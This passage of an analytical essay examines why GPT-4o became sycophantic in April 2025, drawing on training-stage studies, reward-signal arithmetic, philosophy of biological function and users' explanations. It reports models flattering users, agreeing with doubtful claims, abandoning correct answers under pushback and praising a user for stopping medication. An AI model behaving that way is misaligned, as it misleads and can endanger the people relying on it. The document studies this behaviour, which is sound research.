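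Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose study of human ratings weakened the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter, also tested personalisation. They gave 14 models 3,298 invented messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim, and varied what came before the message. The table shows the change in how often the models wrongly agreed.

| What came before the message | Change (percentage points) |
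|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| A profile of a very different person | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long personal conversation, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's profile, then the user's own long conversation | +3.53 |

The profile had an effect only if it matched the person asking. The effect was positive for every model, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in ChatGPT. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often real users of a chatbot with memory are affected.

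Both studies compare the same model with and without information about the user. To explain the April increase in sycophancy, memory would also have to account for the difference between GG and HH. OpenAI restored the older model and did not mention switching off the memory feature. If the feature stayed on throughout, it can explain the increase only if HH used it more than GG did, or used it worse. Memory seems to better explain why some users received much more flattery than others.

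### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

A base model is trained before anyone rates its answers, so any sycophancy it shows must come from something other than those ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for that source in three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their tests measured social sycophancy, which includes validating people's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the average percentage of sycophantic answers across four such measures.

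| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training, in which the models learned from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, changed little. Other tests measured whether the models agreed with users' opinions and whether they abandoned correct answers. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late increases came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which used no human preferences and raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

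Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy and that developers' choice of training data contributes more. But their results do not rule out human approval as a contributing cause. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so some of the flattery in the examples may have come from human ratings. Existing models also write some of OpenAI's fine-tuning examples. If earlier versions of GPT-4o were among them, a new version could have learned their flattery before its own reinforcement learning began. OpenAI has not said whether they were.

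Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree about the origin of sycophancy because they measure different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of five model families on multiple-choice questions and measured how far a user's suggestion moved the model towards a wrong answer. A model changes its answer only if the suggestion outweighs the lead its original answer already had.

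For example, suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, while a more confident model gives them 98% and 1%. The right answer's lead, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, is about 2.1 in the first model and 4.6 in the second. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 3 in both models will change the first model's answer but not the second's, even though it had the same effect on both leads. Post-training made the models' leads between two and twenty times as large, so counting changed answers can make a model look more independent when it is only more confident.

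Base models already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly kept this order. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could be tested largely kept their answers, whereas every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base did. In Tülu 3 this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and weaker after preference training, while in OLMo-2 it grew at every stage of post-training.

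Yang and colleagues got very different results for conversations. Their base models abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers under pressure, more than the finished models did. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals and had a second model judge the free-form replies, some of which were malformed. Yao and colleagues used one short objection and read the model's choice of letter directly. The evidence that base models give way in conversation is therefore weaker than the evidence that they defer to a claim in the prompt.

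Less is known about OpenAI's own base models. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 test by the blogger nostalgebraist, who found that the base models tended to agree with users' opinions very slightly or not at all, while the company's later instruction-tuned models clearly did. That test predates GPT-4o. Neither of the 2026 studies measured extravagant praise, and all their main models were probably far smaller than GPT-4o.

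These findings make it likely that GPT-4o had some tendency to agree with users before any reward signal acted on it. They do not explain why HH was worse than GG, unless something in the earlier stages also changed. The "fresher data" that OpenAI listed among its April changes could have made HH worse if it included more flattering examples, but OpenAI did not say what the data was.

### Sycophancy in other developers' models

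Other companies' chatbots flatter people too, though those companies did not use ChatGPT's ratings. The Decoder cites researchers who say that the problem affects all chatbots to some extent and that GPT-4o was particularly prone to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI without a user profile and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models near the low end.

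Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published for its own chatbot, Claude. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These figures aren't comparable with the GPT-4o results, because Anthropic chose the classifier and the conversations. But they show that a chatbot can be sycophantic in many of the conversations where people are most vulnerable, even when its developer tests for sycophancy.

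Flattery can therefore arise without the user-ratings signal, or human ratings of any kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some rewarded agreement, although the request had not mentioned it. The supportiveness instructions, for example, favoured answers that validated the user's views. The researchers then trained a small Llama model many times from the same starting point, changing only the instructions that an automated judge used to score its answers.

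After 1,000 training steps, models whose judge emphasised one of 20 chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models whose judge favoured the opposite of that value and 37.89% for a model with a neutral judge. The gap between emphasising a value and suppressing it grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the rate in both directions.

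OpenAI also rewards helpfulness and fit with the Model Spec, but has not said whether automated judges score them. If they do, HH could have learned some of its flattery from a reward that nobody thought of as measuring approval. But that reward would have had to change in April to explain the jump.

### The missing training runs

The user-ratings signal is probably the most important of the known changes in April, although the evidence is indirect. It was new, it could both weaken the primary reward signal and favour agreement, and OpenAI's teams blamed the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. The old system prompt was already in place, and the memory feature may have been there throughout. But OpenAI has published no comparison of training runs with and without the signal, so nobody outside the company can say whether it caused a fifth of the increase in sycophancy or nearly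 all of it.

OpenAI could run an experiment like Bhattacharjee and colleagues', which varies one factor and keeps everything else the same. The following comparisons would distinguish between the main explanations.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|
| GG's recipe, with and without the user-ratings signal | The signal's effect without the other April changes |
| HH's recipe, with and without the signal | Its effect alongside the other April changes |
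| HH's recipe, with real clicks and with the same clicks shuffled at random among the answers | The effect of users' preferences, apart from any dilution of the primary reward signal |
| HH's recipe, with and without the memory changes, then with and without the fresher data | The effect of each of these changes |
| GG's recipe, with and without users' side-by-side choices | How much of the earlier flattery came from users' preferences |
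| GG before and after reinforcement learning | How much flattery was there before any reward signal acted |

The engineers would need to repeat each training run several times, because two runs of the same recipe can produce noticeably different models. This matters especially for HH, which OpenAI picked from many candidates partly because users liked it, so it may have been more flattering than the models its recipe usually produces. The engineers should also test every finished model with both system prompts, and with memory on and off, which needs no further training. Praise, agreement with false claims and endorsement of bad plans need separate scores, since a change in one may not affect the others.

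Even with a complete set of runs, the share of the increase in flattery due to the ratings signal might depend on the order in which the changes were added. In the earlier worked example, adding a user-ratings signal to the primary signal raised flattery from 3% of answers to about 8%. Suppose that fresher data had also doubled the starting model's flattery, from 20% to 40%. With the fresher data alone, flattery after training would again be about 8%, but with both changes it would be about 20%. The signal would account for less than a third of the increase if engineers added it first and more than two-thirds if they added it last. Averaging the two orders gives about half, but averaging is only a convention for dividing the increase.

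This could be how changes that "had looked beneficial individually" went wrong together, particularly since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have caught a small rise. It also means the comparisons have to include combinations of changes. The three changes OpenAI named give eight combinations, and OpenAI said there were other changes.

OpenAI may have built some of these models as candidates for the April update, and if it kept them, it could score them for sycophancy without training anything new. Outside researchers could run the same comparisons on open models such as OLMo, whose developers publish their training recipes, but they would not have ChatGPT's thumbs ratings or OpenAI's primary reward signal.

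## Whether the behaviour was selected for flattery

Comparing training runs with and without the user-ratings signal would show how much flattery the signal added, but not whether flattery was what it rewarded. Users may have clicked thumbs-up because an answer agreed with them, made them feel understood or praised them. If these qualities usually came together, training on the clicks would have increased all of them. Deciding which one training selected for requires an account of what distinguishes a behaviour's function from its by-products, a question philosophers of biology have debated since the 1970s.

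### Two theories of function

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that history explains the difference. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, substantively revised February 2026) sets out this definition and the debate that followed. If agreeable answers became more common because they got more clicks, then getting clicks was their function in Wright's sense.

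The definition is too broad, though. Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample in 1976, in which a scientist notices a leak in a hose of poisonous gas and passes out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and it releases gas because it is there, yet nobody would call releasing gas its function.

Ruth Millikan (1984) and Karen Neander (1991) closed this gap by requiring a history of natural selection. Their selected-effects theory holds that a trait's function is the effect of earlier traits of the same type that helped bring the present one into existence. This wording follows García-Valdecasas and Deacon. Their paper, *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, rejects the theory but calls it the most widely accepted historical account. The leak has no function on this theory because leaking did not help earlier leaks produce new ones.

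One objection to defining function by selection history is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in 1616, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replied in 1989 that "function" is a theoretical term in modern biology and need not match what Harvey had in mind. Similarly, a user who knew nothing about OpenAI's training could see in April 2025 that ChatGPT's flattery kept people talking, but whether that effect explains the flattery's presence depends on the training.

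Under the selected-effects theory, a trait can also malfunction by failing to do what it was selected for, as a heart does when it cannot pump. If training strengthened agreement because agreement pleased users, then HH, the April version, was doing what training had selected for when it congratulated someone on stopping medication. That response broke the Model Spec, but it was not a malfunction in this sense.

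Robert Cummins (1975) used functions to explain how a system does something, such as how a body delivers oxygen. On his account, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of how the part came to be there. To apply this to GPT-4o, one has to choose a capacity. Flattery has a function in ChatGPT's capacity to bring people back every day to the extent that it helps, even if it got into the model by accident. It also has a function in ChatGPT's capacity to strengthen a delusion. According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers like that this approach extends to disease, while others think it strays too far from how biologists talk. Cummins also accepted that it leaves no room for malfunction.

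Millikan and others have argued that biology needs both notions of function, and the GPT-4o case does too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they would return to a chatbot that endorsed them, which is decent evidence that flattery can have a function in Cummins's sense. The experiments don't show why GPT-4o flattered people, because a trait can be useful to a company without having been selected for that usefulness, just as noses support glasses but didn't evolve to do so.

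### Whether training is a kind of selection

Millikan and Neander had organisms in mind, and a neural network in training has no parents or offspring. Several philosophers have extended the theory to changes within one lifetime, such as a brain learning something new. The encyclopedia credits Garson (2017) with a version in which differential retention takes the place of differential reproduction. On that version, training may count as selection because it retains some tendencies and discards others.

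Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this family of theories to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They say it is "less clear" whether training involves the relevant kind of selection than whether it involves learning. But they argue that engineers select among designs for any artefact, so a language model has at least as much selection behind it as other tools do. They add that, on some prominent theories, learning alone can give a system functions.

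They also separate a model's proximate function, predicting the next piece of text, from ultimate functions that it can acquire when people rate its answers. If raters reward truthful answers, they argue, the model acquires the function of producing true statements, and it keeps that function even if it often fails. (Prey animals often flee when there is no predator, but detecting predators is still what their alarm is for.)

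Their argument doesn't transfer easily to the thumbs-up button. It concerns workers whom a company has instructed to rank answers by explicit norms such as honesty, whereas ChatGPT's users had no instructions. Even instructed workers reward the answers they believe to be true, so a worker who shares the user's mistake will reward it. Someone could therefore argue that the training gave the model the function of producing statements that raters accept.

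People often deny that training is selection because it lacks a population, but *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that selection doesn't need one. On Arthur's account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Reproduction is only one way of meeting these conditions. Arthur's example is a single lock, never copied, with 23 wheels of letters that must spell out a line from *Hamlet*. If someone spun all the wheels once a second, hitting the phrase by luck would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the expected time would be about ten minutes.

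Arthur counts neural networks among the examples. The hardest condition for them to meet is random variation, because training computes which way to move each weight. This may matter less than it seems. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights change at random, with each change kept or rejected according to its effect on the network's error. When the changes are small, the network behaves as if it were following the computed direction with some noise, even without a population of networks.

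Reinforcement learning also has a random step. The model samples several answers to a prompt before any are scored, so the answers vary without regard to their scores. Scoring then affects which kinds of answer the model gives more often. This seems close enough to selection to make it worth asking whether the behaviour was selected for flattery. It is weaker support for the claim that a tendency in GPT-4o has a function in exactly the sense that a heart does.

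### The likeness to Price's equation

There is also a mathematical reason to treat training as selection. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w × Δθ)

θ is a trait, such as beak length, and w is relative fitness, the factor by which a type's share of the population changes. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when types with more of the trait tend to grow in share. E is an average over the types, and Δθ is the change in the trait within a type. The covariance part is the effect of some types becoming more common than others, and the remainder is the effect of changes within types.

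The formula Shapira and colleagues derived for training has the same form. The types are the possible answers to a prompt, and the trait is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. An answer's relative fitness is its weight, exp(β × r), divided by Z. Reweighting makes answers more or less common but does not alter them, so the second part is zero and the covariance is the whole change. In the worked example with a weight of 0.7 on user ratings, the relative fitness is about 1.79 for a flattering answer and 0.80 for a plain one. The covariance is 0.16, which matches the rise in the share of flattering answers from 20% to 36%.

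Frank takes the comparison further with a version of Price's equation that covers both natural selection and the standard methods of training neural networks. As the variation in a population shrinks, the equation becomes a rule for updating a single set of parameters. Each update consists of a push towards better performance, a rescaling of that push, a bias and some noise.

The generality of Price's equation limits how much this proves. Frank describes it as notation that assumes nothing about what the values are or how they change. OpenAI noted in its postmortem that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters in 30% of conversations about personal advice and 5% of all others. If the share of advice conversations grows from 10% to 20%, flattery overall rises from 7.5% to 10% without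 any change to the model. If the types are kinds of conversation, the entire rise appears as covariance in the equation, even though flattery's effects need not have caused any of it.

The idealised equation also describes training imperfectly, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. An update that rewards warmth towards a grieving user may also change how the model responds to a business plan, and reweighting the answers to one prompt cannot describe that effect.

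The larger problem for identifying a function is that covariance does not establish causation. If flattering answers score well, the covariance between flattery and score is positive whether the flattery raised the score or only accompanied something else that did.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" in 1984 with his son's toy (passage reproduced on the blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. When someone shakes it, balls of different sizes fall until they reach a disc they cannot pass, so the smallest end up at the bottom. Balls of the same size share a colour, and the smallest are black. Sober says that there is selection *of* black balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* small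 ones, because their size causes them to get there.

The training that produced a flattering version of ChatGPT clearly involved selection of flattery, but it was selection for flattery only if flattery itself raised the scores. One way to test this is to edit the chatbot's answers, adding praise to some without changing the advice and changing the advice in others without changing the praise, and then see which edits raise the reward. OpenAI could do this with the reward signals from April without retraining anything.

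Without a direct test, the best evidence comes from experiments on how people rate answers, which suggest that they reward agreement more than praise. Cheng and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to answers that endorsed what they had done, while a warm style made no significant difference. In the *Social Sycophancy Scale* study, people trusted a chatbot less when it seemed obsequious. The extravagant compliments in April's famous screenshots may therefore have been a by-product of selection for something else. But these experiments used other chatbots and asked for considered ratings, and people may reward different things when they click a quick rating in the middle of a conversation.

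If training selected for agreement, there would also need to be some reason that compliments increased with it. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement are largely separate inside the models they examined, so strengthening one need not strengthen the other. The two could still have increased together if answers in the training data that endorsed the user also tended to praise them. Or praise may have received clicks of its own at particular moments, as Meta found with friendly goodbyes at the end of conversations.

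Saying that training selected for "whatever earned a thumbs-up" has to be true, but it doesn't explain why users clicked, just as saying that the toy selects for balls that can reach the bottom is correct but leaves out their size. A useful answer picks out a property that explains the clicks. The most plausible one may be that the answer made the user feel understood or supported, which is broader than either praise or agreement. Validating someone's anger would have this effect without any compliment, and OpenAI reported that HH also validated anger.

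If training selected for praise, penalising praise would solve most of the problem. If it selected for making users feel supported, the same penalty would leave that selection pressure in place, and the next round of training would probably strengthen another supportive habit, such as playing down risks. This could happen even if the model had no goals, because training itself would produce the new habit.

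The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that a history of selection can ever settle what a behaviour was selected for. A frog snaps at flies, but if flies are the only small dark flying things in its surroundings, then catching flies and catching small dark flying things would have helped its ancestors equally. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) relays this objection in its account of theories that ground meaning in biological function. The problem is milder for a chatbot than for frogs, whose ancestors left no records, because agreement and praise do not always occur together in users' conversations and engineers can produce one without the other. But asking users why they clicked will not separate feeling supported from getting good advice if they cannot tell the two apart, as some of Cheng and colleagues' participants apparently could not.

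### What a weakened restraint selects for

According to OpenAI, the April changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This makes it harder to tell whether training selected for flattery, because a behaviour can spread either when training starts to favour it or when it stops opposing it.

Guppies show how selection for a trait can combine with the removal of a check on it. Female guppies tend to prefer colourful males, but predators also find those males more easily. In work published in 1980, the biologist John Endler moved guppies away from their most dangerous predators, and the males became more colourful over the following generations. The move explains why colour increased when it did, but without the females' preference a male would have gained little by being bright. In OpenAI's account, the primary reward signal corresponds to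 the predators and the user-ratings signal to the females.

In the invented example, training on the primary signal alone reduces flattery from the starting model's 20% to 3%, while giving user ratings a weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 10%. Training has therefore selected against flattery relative to the starting model, even though the ratings have more than tripled it relative to a release trained on the primary signal alone. Why the model flatters people at all is a separate question from why it flatters them more than last month's model did, and a selected function can explain one without explaining the other.

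The increase from 3% to 10% also has two causes. Adding a signal that gave every answer the same score would raise flattery to about 6% by diluting the pressure against it, and only the rise from 6% to 10% depends on users' liking for flattery. A selected-effects theorist should say that pleasing users explains the second rise, and that the first was the return of a tendency the starting model already had.

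Nobody outside OpenAI can make this division for HH, because it requires training runs that are not public. But Yang and colleagues' small open models were already highly sycophantic before any preference training. If GPT-4o was like them, OpenAI's reinforcement learning may have been selecting against flattery on balance all along, and the surge the public saw in April would have come from it doing so less strongly than before.

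Given this possibility, a claim such as "OpenAI trained ChatGPT to flatter" needs a baseline, which for users is the previous version. The surge would still be just as real, and the ratings could still have done harm.

### Choosing answers and choosing a model

Developing HH involved two stages of selection, first among answers during reinforcement learning and then among finished models, when staff chose one to release. Flattery could have been selected for at one stage and been only a by-product of selection for something else at the other.

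Shapira and colleagues' test of drawing several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one resembles the choice of a finished model. They call it best-of-N, where N is the number of answers, and prove that it changes the rate of a behaviour by

N × Cov(g, U<sup>N−1</sup>)

where g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one. Unlike their formula for training, this one describes the procedure exactly. The same mathematics applies to picking the best of several models, provided that each is an independent draw. Suppose that half of the models a team might build are noticeably flattering and that users always prefer those. With five candidates, the chance that the winner is flattering rises from 50% to 97%. If users' preferences have nothing to do with flattery, it stays at 50%.

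OpenAI's engineers designed the candidate models as variations on a recipe, so they were not independent draws. If every candidate included the user-ratings signal and flattered people about equally, the A/B test could not have selected for flattery, and all of it came from training. If only some did, the test may have added a good deal. OpenAI has not said how the candidates differed.

It is also uncertain what the A/B test selected for, since users may have preferred HH for its other improvements. Under Sober's distinction, if a version of HH with the same abilities and less flattery would still have won, the test picked a flattering model for other reasons. Otherwise, flattery was part of what the test selected for, whatever the staff who read the results believed.

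Training rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up clicks among its main measures. The two therefore had much the same weaknesses, and a habit that earned clicks without helping anyone could pass both. OpenAI overruled the expert testers, who had applied a different standard.

Flattery may also lose its appeal as it becomes common. In biology, a trait can help while it is rare and harm once it is widespread. The encyclopedia reports that Christie and colleagues (2022) consider such cases common enough to be a problem for the selected-effects theory. Samir Okasha replied that the problem is smaller if the population usually settles at a stable balance. Users may well approve of an occasional compliment but be annoyed by the twentieth in a day. The ratings that OpenAI trained on came from earlier, less flattering models, so they could have favoured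 slightly more praise without showing how users would react to praise in nearly every answer. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a model that did well on users' approval provoked a backlash within days. OpenAI withdrew HH long before any balance could emerge.

### Darwin's unconscious selection

Darwin described a similar kind of choice in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In what he called methodical selection, breeders have a particular change in mind and choose parents to produce it. But people also change a breed without meaning to, by keeping and breeding from their best animals, and he called this unconscious selection. His examples include two flocks of Leicester sheep descended from the same stock. Their owners bred them separately for over fifty years with no wish to alter them, and the flocks came to look like different varieties.

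OpenAI's choice of HH was partly unconscious selection, as when a bakery repeats its best-selling recipe. Staff kept the version that users liked best, and by their account nobody wanted a flatterer. But OpenAI did deliberately select for approval. It built a signal from users' approval and tested its candidates for approval, and in doing so it unconsciously selected for flattery.

The comparison is weak in two respects. Darwin's cases depend on small differences that accumulate over generations, whereas OpenAI chose HH once and withdrew it before it could influence any successor. Accumulation is more plausible over the series of GPT-4o updates, if each built on the recipe of the one before. Darwin's breeders also had no one to tell them what they were doing, but a member of OpenAI's Model Behavior team had noticed the over-the-top validation before the release. Whoever approved HH may still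 have selected flattery unconsciously, but only if the warning did not reach or persuade them.

### Whether the function changed after April

By late April 2025 OpenAI knew that its model flattered people, so any later decision to keep the model was no longer unconscious. Whether this gave the flattery a new function depends on how far back one looks. Feathers, for example, may first have spread because they helped in mating displays, and later have been useful for warmth and then for flight, so it is unhelpful to ask what their function is without specifying a time. Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) proposed a "modern history" theory, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained it recently, whatever first made it spread. He was writing about biology, so applying the theory to a company's product decisions extends it.

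HH has no modern history, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. GG, the March version that replaced it, does. OpenAI kept GG at the end of April for its gains in maths, science and coding, although Altman had called it too sycophantic. The company knew about the flattery, but the flattery was not a reason for keeping GG, so the decision gave it no function. In Sober's terms, there was selection of a flattering model, but selection for its ability in maths, science and coding.

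The restoration in August 2025 is the better candidate for a change of function. By then OpenAI had a stronger model, so ability no longer explained why GPT-4o stayed. OpenAI brought it back because paying customers missed the way it talked, and from then on it stayed available in the app as an option people had to choose. If they chose it for its agreeableness, keeping those customers became the function of that trait, even if training had first strengthened it for another effect, such as earning quick clicks from strangers.

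But if the customers who asked for GPT-4o back missed its warmth and familiarity rather than its flattery, then the model was selected for those qualities and the flattery came with them. OpenAI could have tested this by offering the same customers a version that was just as warm but more willing to disagree, and seeing whether they still asked for the old one.

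## How users and reporters explained the flattery

Reporters, critics and users who wrote about GPT-4o in April 2025 wanted to know who or what was responsible for its flattery. Most attributed it to the company, to training, or to the model's eagerness to please. Hardly any of them asked which property of the model's answers training had selected for. They had little information, since OpenAI had published only one short explanation by the end of the month.

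### Explanations in April and May 2025

A post on OpenAI's own forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quoted the company's stated wish for a more "intuitive and effective" personality. The writer thought it more likely that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to flatter people so that they would talk for longer, come to depend on it and eventually pay. The post's only evidence was the flattery and its commercial usefulness. It had one like, so it illustrates the view but doesn't show how many people held it.

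The writer was right that OpenAI had a business motive, since HH, the April version, did well in the A/B test partly because users came back more often. But a company can profit from a trait it never planned, and nothing made public so far shows that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter users. The writer's demand that OpenAI change how it evaluates its models was reasonable whether or not the flattery was planned.

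Most news reports followed OpenAI in blaming training. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) called the uncritical praise an "unintended side effect" and explained that OpenAI had optimised the model using thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. This went slightly further than OpenAI had on 29 April, when it blamed short-term feedback without saying it meant the thumbs signals. VentureBeat's reading was sensible, and OpenAI largely confirmed it on 2 May.

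Reporters were more confident than OpenAI about the cause. The Decoder reported that OpenAI said immediate thumbs-up signals had too much influence and had skewed reinforcement learning, which is firmer than OpenAI's wording in either post. VentureBeat stated as fact that the effect was unintended, which no reporter could have checked at the time. These reports identified the mechanism that now has the best evidence behind it, but they did not tell readers how uncertain that explanation was.

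Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage, except that it covered "an AI personality bug". "Bug" is fair if it means nobody wanted the result, but it describes the mechanism less well. A bug usually makes software depart from what its engineers specified, whereas HH seems to have learned what its reward signals favoured.

Other writers described the chatbot as a character with aims. Kumar (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Rolls Back GPT-4o’s Latest Update to Address Sycophancy* that it had behaved "quite cunningly, to win over the users". Engadget called it a "weirdo" in its headline. Both articles then attributed the behaviour to OpenAI's adjustments to the default personality, so the talk of aims was probably a vivid description rather than a rival explanation. OpenAI's own phrase "aimed to please" may also have been a vivid description.

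Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written after a later New York Times article on chatbots and delusions, defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. Anyone who adopts that definition assumes, before looking at the evidence, that a flattering chatbot has a goal. The phrase "eager to please" predicted HH's replies well, but it went too far as a literal claim about the model, because the published exchanges fit a set of habits slightly better than a goal.

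### The company that "turned a dial"

The best-known image of the episode, a dial, comes from the investigation Hill and Valentino-DeVries published seven months later, in November. They opened by describing a company that "turns a dial" on a hugely popular product and "inadvertently" unsettles the minds of some people who use it. They later wrote that the dial had made usage go up and that OpenAI was now looking for the best setting.

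The image is accurate about usage. An A/B test assigns versions to users at random, so OpenAI could see that HH itself, and not some other change that week, was bringing people back. It had no comparable measure of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

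The image of a dial is misleading about the engineers' control, because a person who turns a dial knows what it adjusts. OpenAI's engineers had no control labeled "flattery". The closest equivalent was the weight they gave to exchanges that users liked, and someone could have raised that weight in the honest belief that it would improve the answers.

Other writers repeated the image of the dial, but not all of them kept the qualifier "inadvertently". The Decoder kept its sense, writing that the company had "unintentionally" deepened crises among vulnerable users. A blogger, varunprajan, in *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, extended the image to Meta, X and YouTube and wrote that OpenAI has a dial "for psychosis", which suggests that the company knows it is adjusting people's sanity. The blogger's full argument was more careful: technology companies are not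 "totally callous", since a company that cared only about engagement would not have withdrawn HH, but a company able to raise engagement so easily will always be tempted to do it. The record, including the October 2025 memo that set a target for daily users, supports this version well.

### What ChatGPT users said on Reddit

The largest study of users' own explanations is by Noshin and colleagues, who analysed posts in r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members that OpenAI does not run. On 1 January 2026, they searched the forum for material from July to December 2025, using the 73 words and phrases from academic papers that were closest in meaning to "sycophancy". This gave them 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users. They read a selection closely, grouped what they found into themes, and estimated how common some themes were by counting related words across the whole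 collection.

Users offered four main explanations for ChatGPT's sycophancy. The last column of the table judges each against what is known about April.

| Explanation | What users argued | How well it fits the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | Raters give higher scores to answers that affirm their views, so the model learns to agree | Best supported, though its share of the increase is unknown |
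| Training data | The model learned from people, who prefer validation to facts | May explain an older tendency to agree, but explains a sudden rise only if the data changed |
| Business decision | OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to keep users engaged, win subscribers and avoid liability | Right that OpenAI valued return visits; no evidence of a plan to flatter |
| Users' own behaviour | The chatbot mirrors what each person brings, and people's habits shape it for everyone | Right that users' clicks entered the training; wrong if it means that one person's chats change the shared model from day to day |

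One user who favoured the business explanation cited the old system prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe. The instruction shows that OpenAI wanted the chatbot to adapt its tone to the user, but OpenAI later ruled out the instruction as the cause of the April surge in flattery.

Noshin and colleagues give a figure for only one of the four explanations. They estimate that about 0.05% of the discussion attributed the flattery to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is roughly 70 posts and comments if the percentage is a share of all of them. By the same method, they estimate that about 8% covered custom prompts or instructions that reduce the flattery, around 9.5% expressed serious concerns about it, and around 10% expressed positive feelings about it. These users seem to have discussed coping with the flattery, or enjoying it, far more than where it came from.

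But 0.05% is probably an underestimate. A word count would miss a user who gave the same explanation without the technical term, for example by writing that OpenAI "trained it on our likes." The denominator is also inflated because it includes every comment on each post, and many of those comments may have had nothing to do with why ChatGPT flattered people. The researchers call such figures estimates, not true prevalence. They say only that "many" users held the business explanation, so readers cannot tell from the study which explanation was most popular.

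The study is also weak evidence of what people thought in April. The earliest posts date from two months after the rollback, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, so users were often talking about other versions. By then they could also have read OpenAI's two posts and news of the first lawsuits, so their theories were not independent of the press's. One user recalled that the April release had been objective and that ChatGPT became too agreeable only after May, which is close to the reverse of what happened. Reddit's users also tend to be younger, more Western and more technical than ChatGPT users overall.

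Noshin and colleagues paraphrased every quotation to protect people's identities, so their examples show what users argued but not the words they used. The study has no category for the third public explanation, that the model was eager to please. Without the original wording, a reader cannot tell how often users spoke of the chatbot as wanting something. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) drew on the same 3,600 posts, so it does not provide a second sample.

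Users' beliefs about what caused the flattery can affect how they react to it. One Reddit user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, and wrote of losing all motivation after learning that the people-pleasing was, in the user's view, intentional. Someone who believed that ratings had skewed the model might have been just as disappointed in the project, but would have had less reason to feel deceived by OpenAI.

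### Asking people directly

Interviews avoid some of the problems of searching a forum. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people, most of them young, eleven scenarios in which a chatbot manipulated its user, each alongside a neutral reply. The researchers asked whether anything seemed manipulative and who was responsible. One scenario, in which the chatbot praised a user for stopping medication, closely resembled an exchange from April. One participant found the praise heart-warming at first, then felt deceived after reading the more responsible reply.

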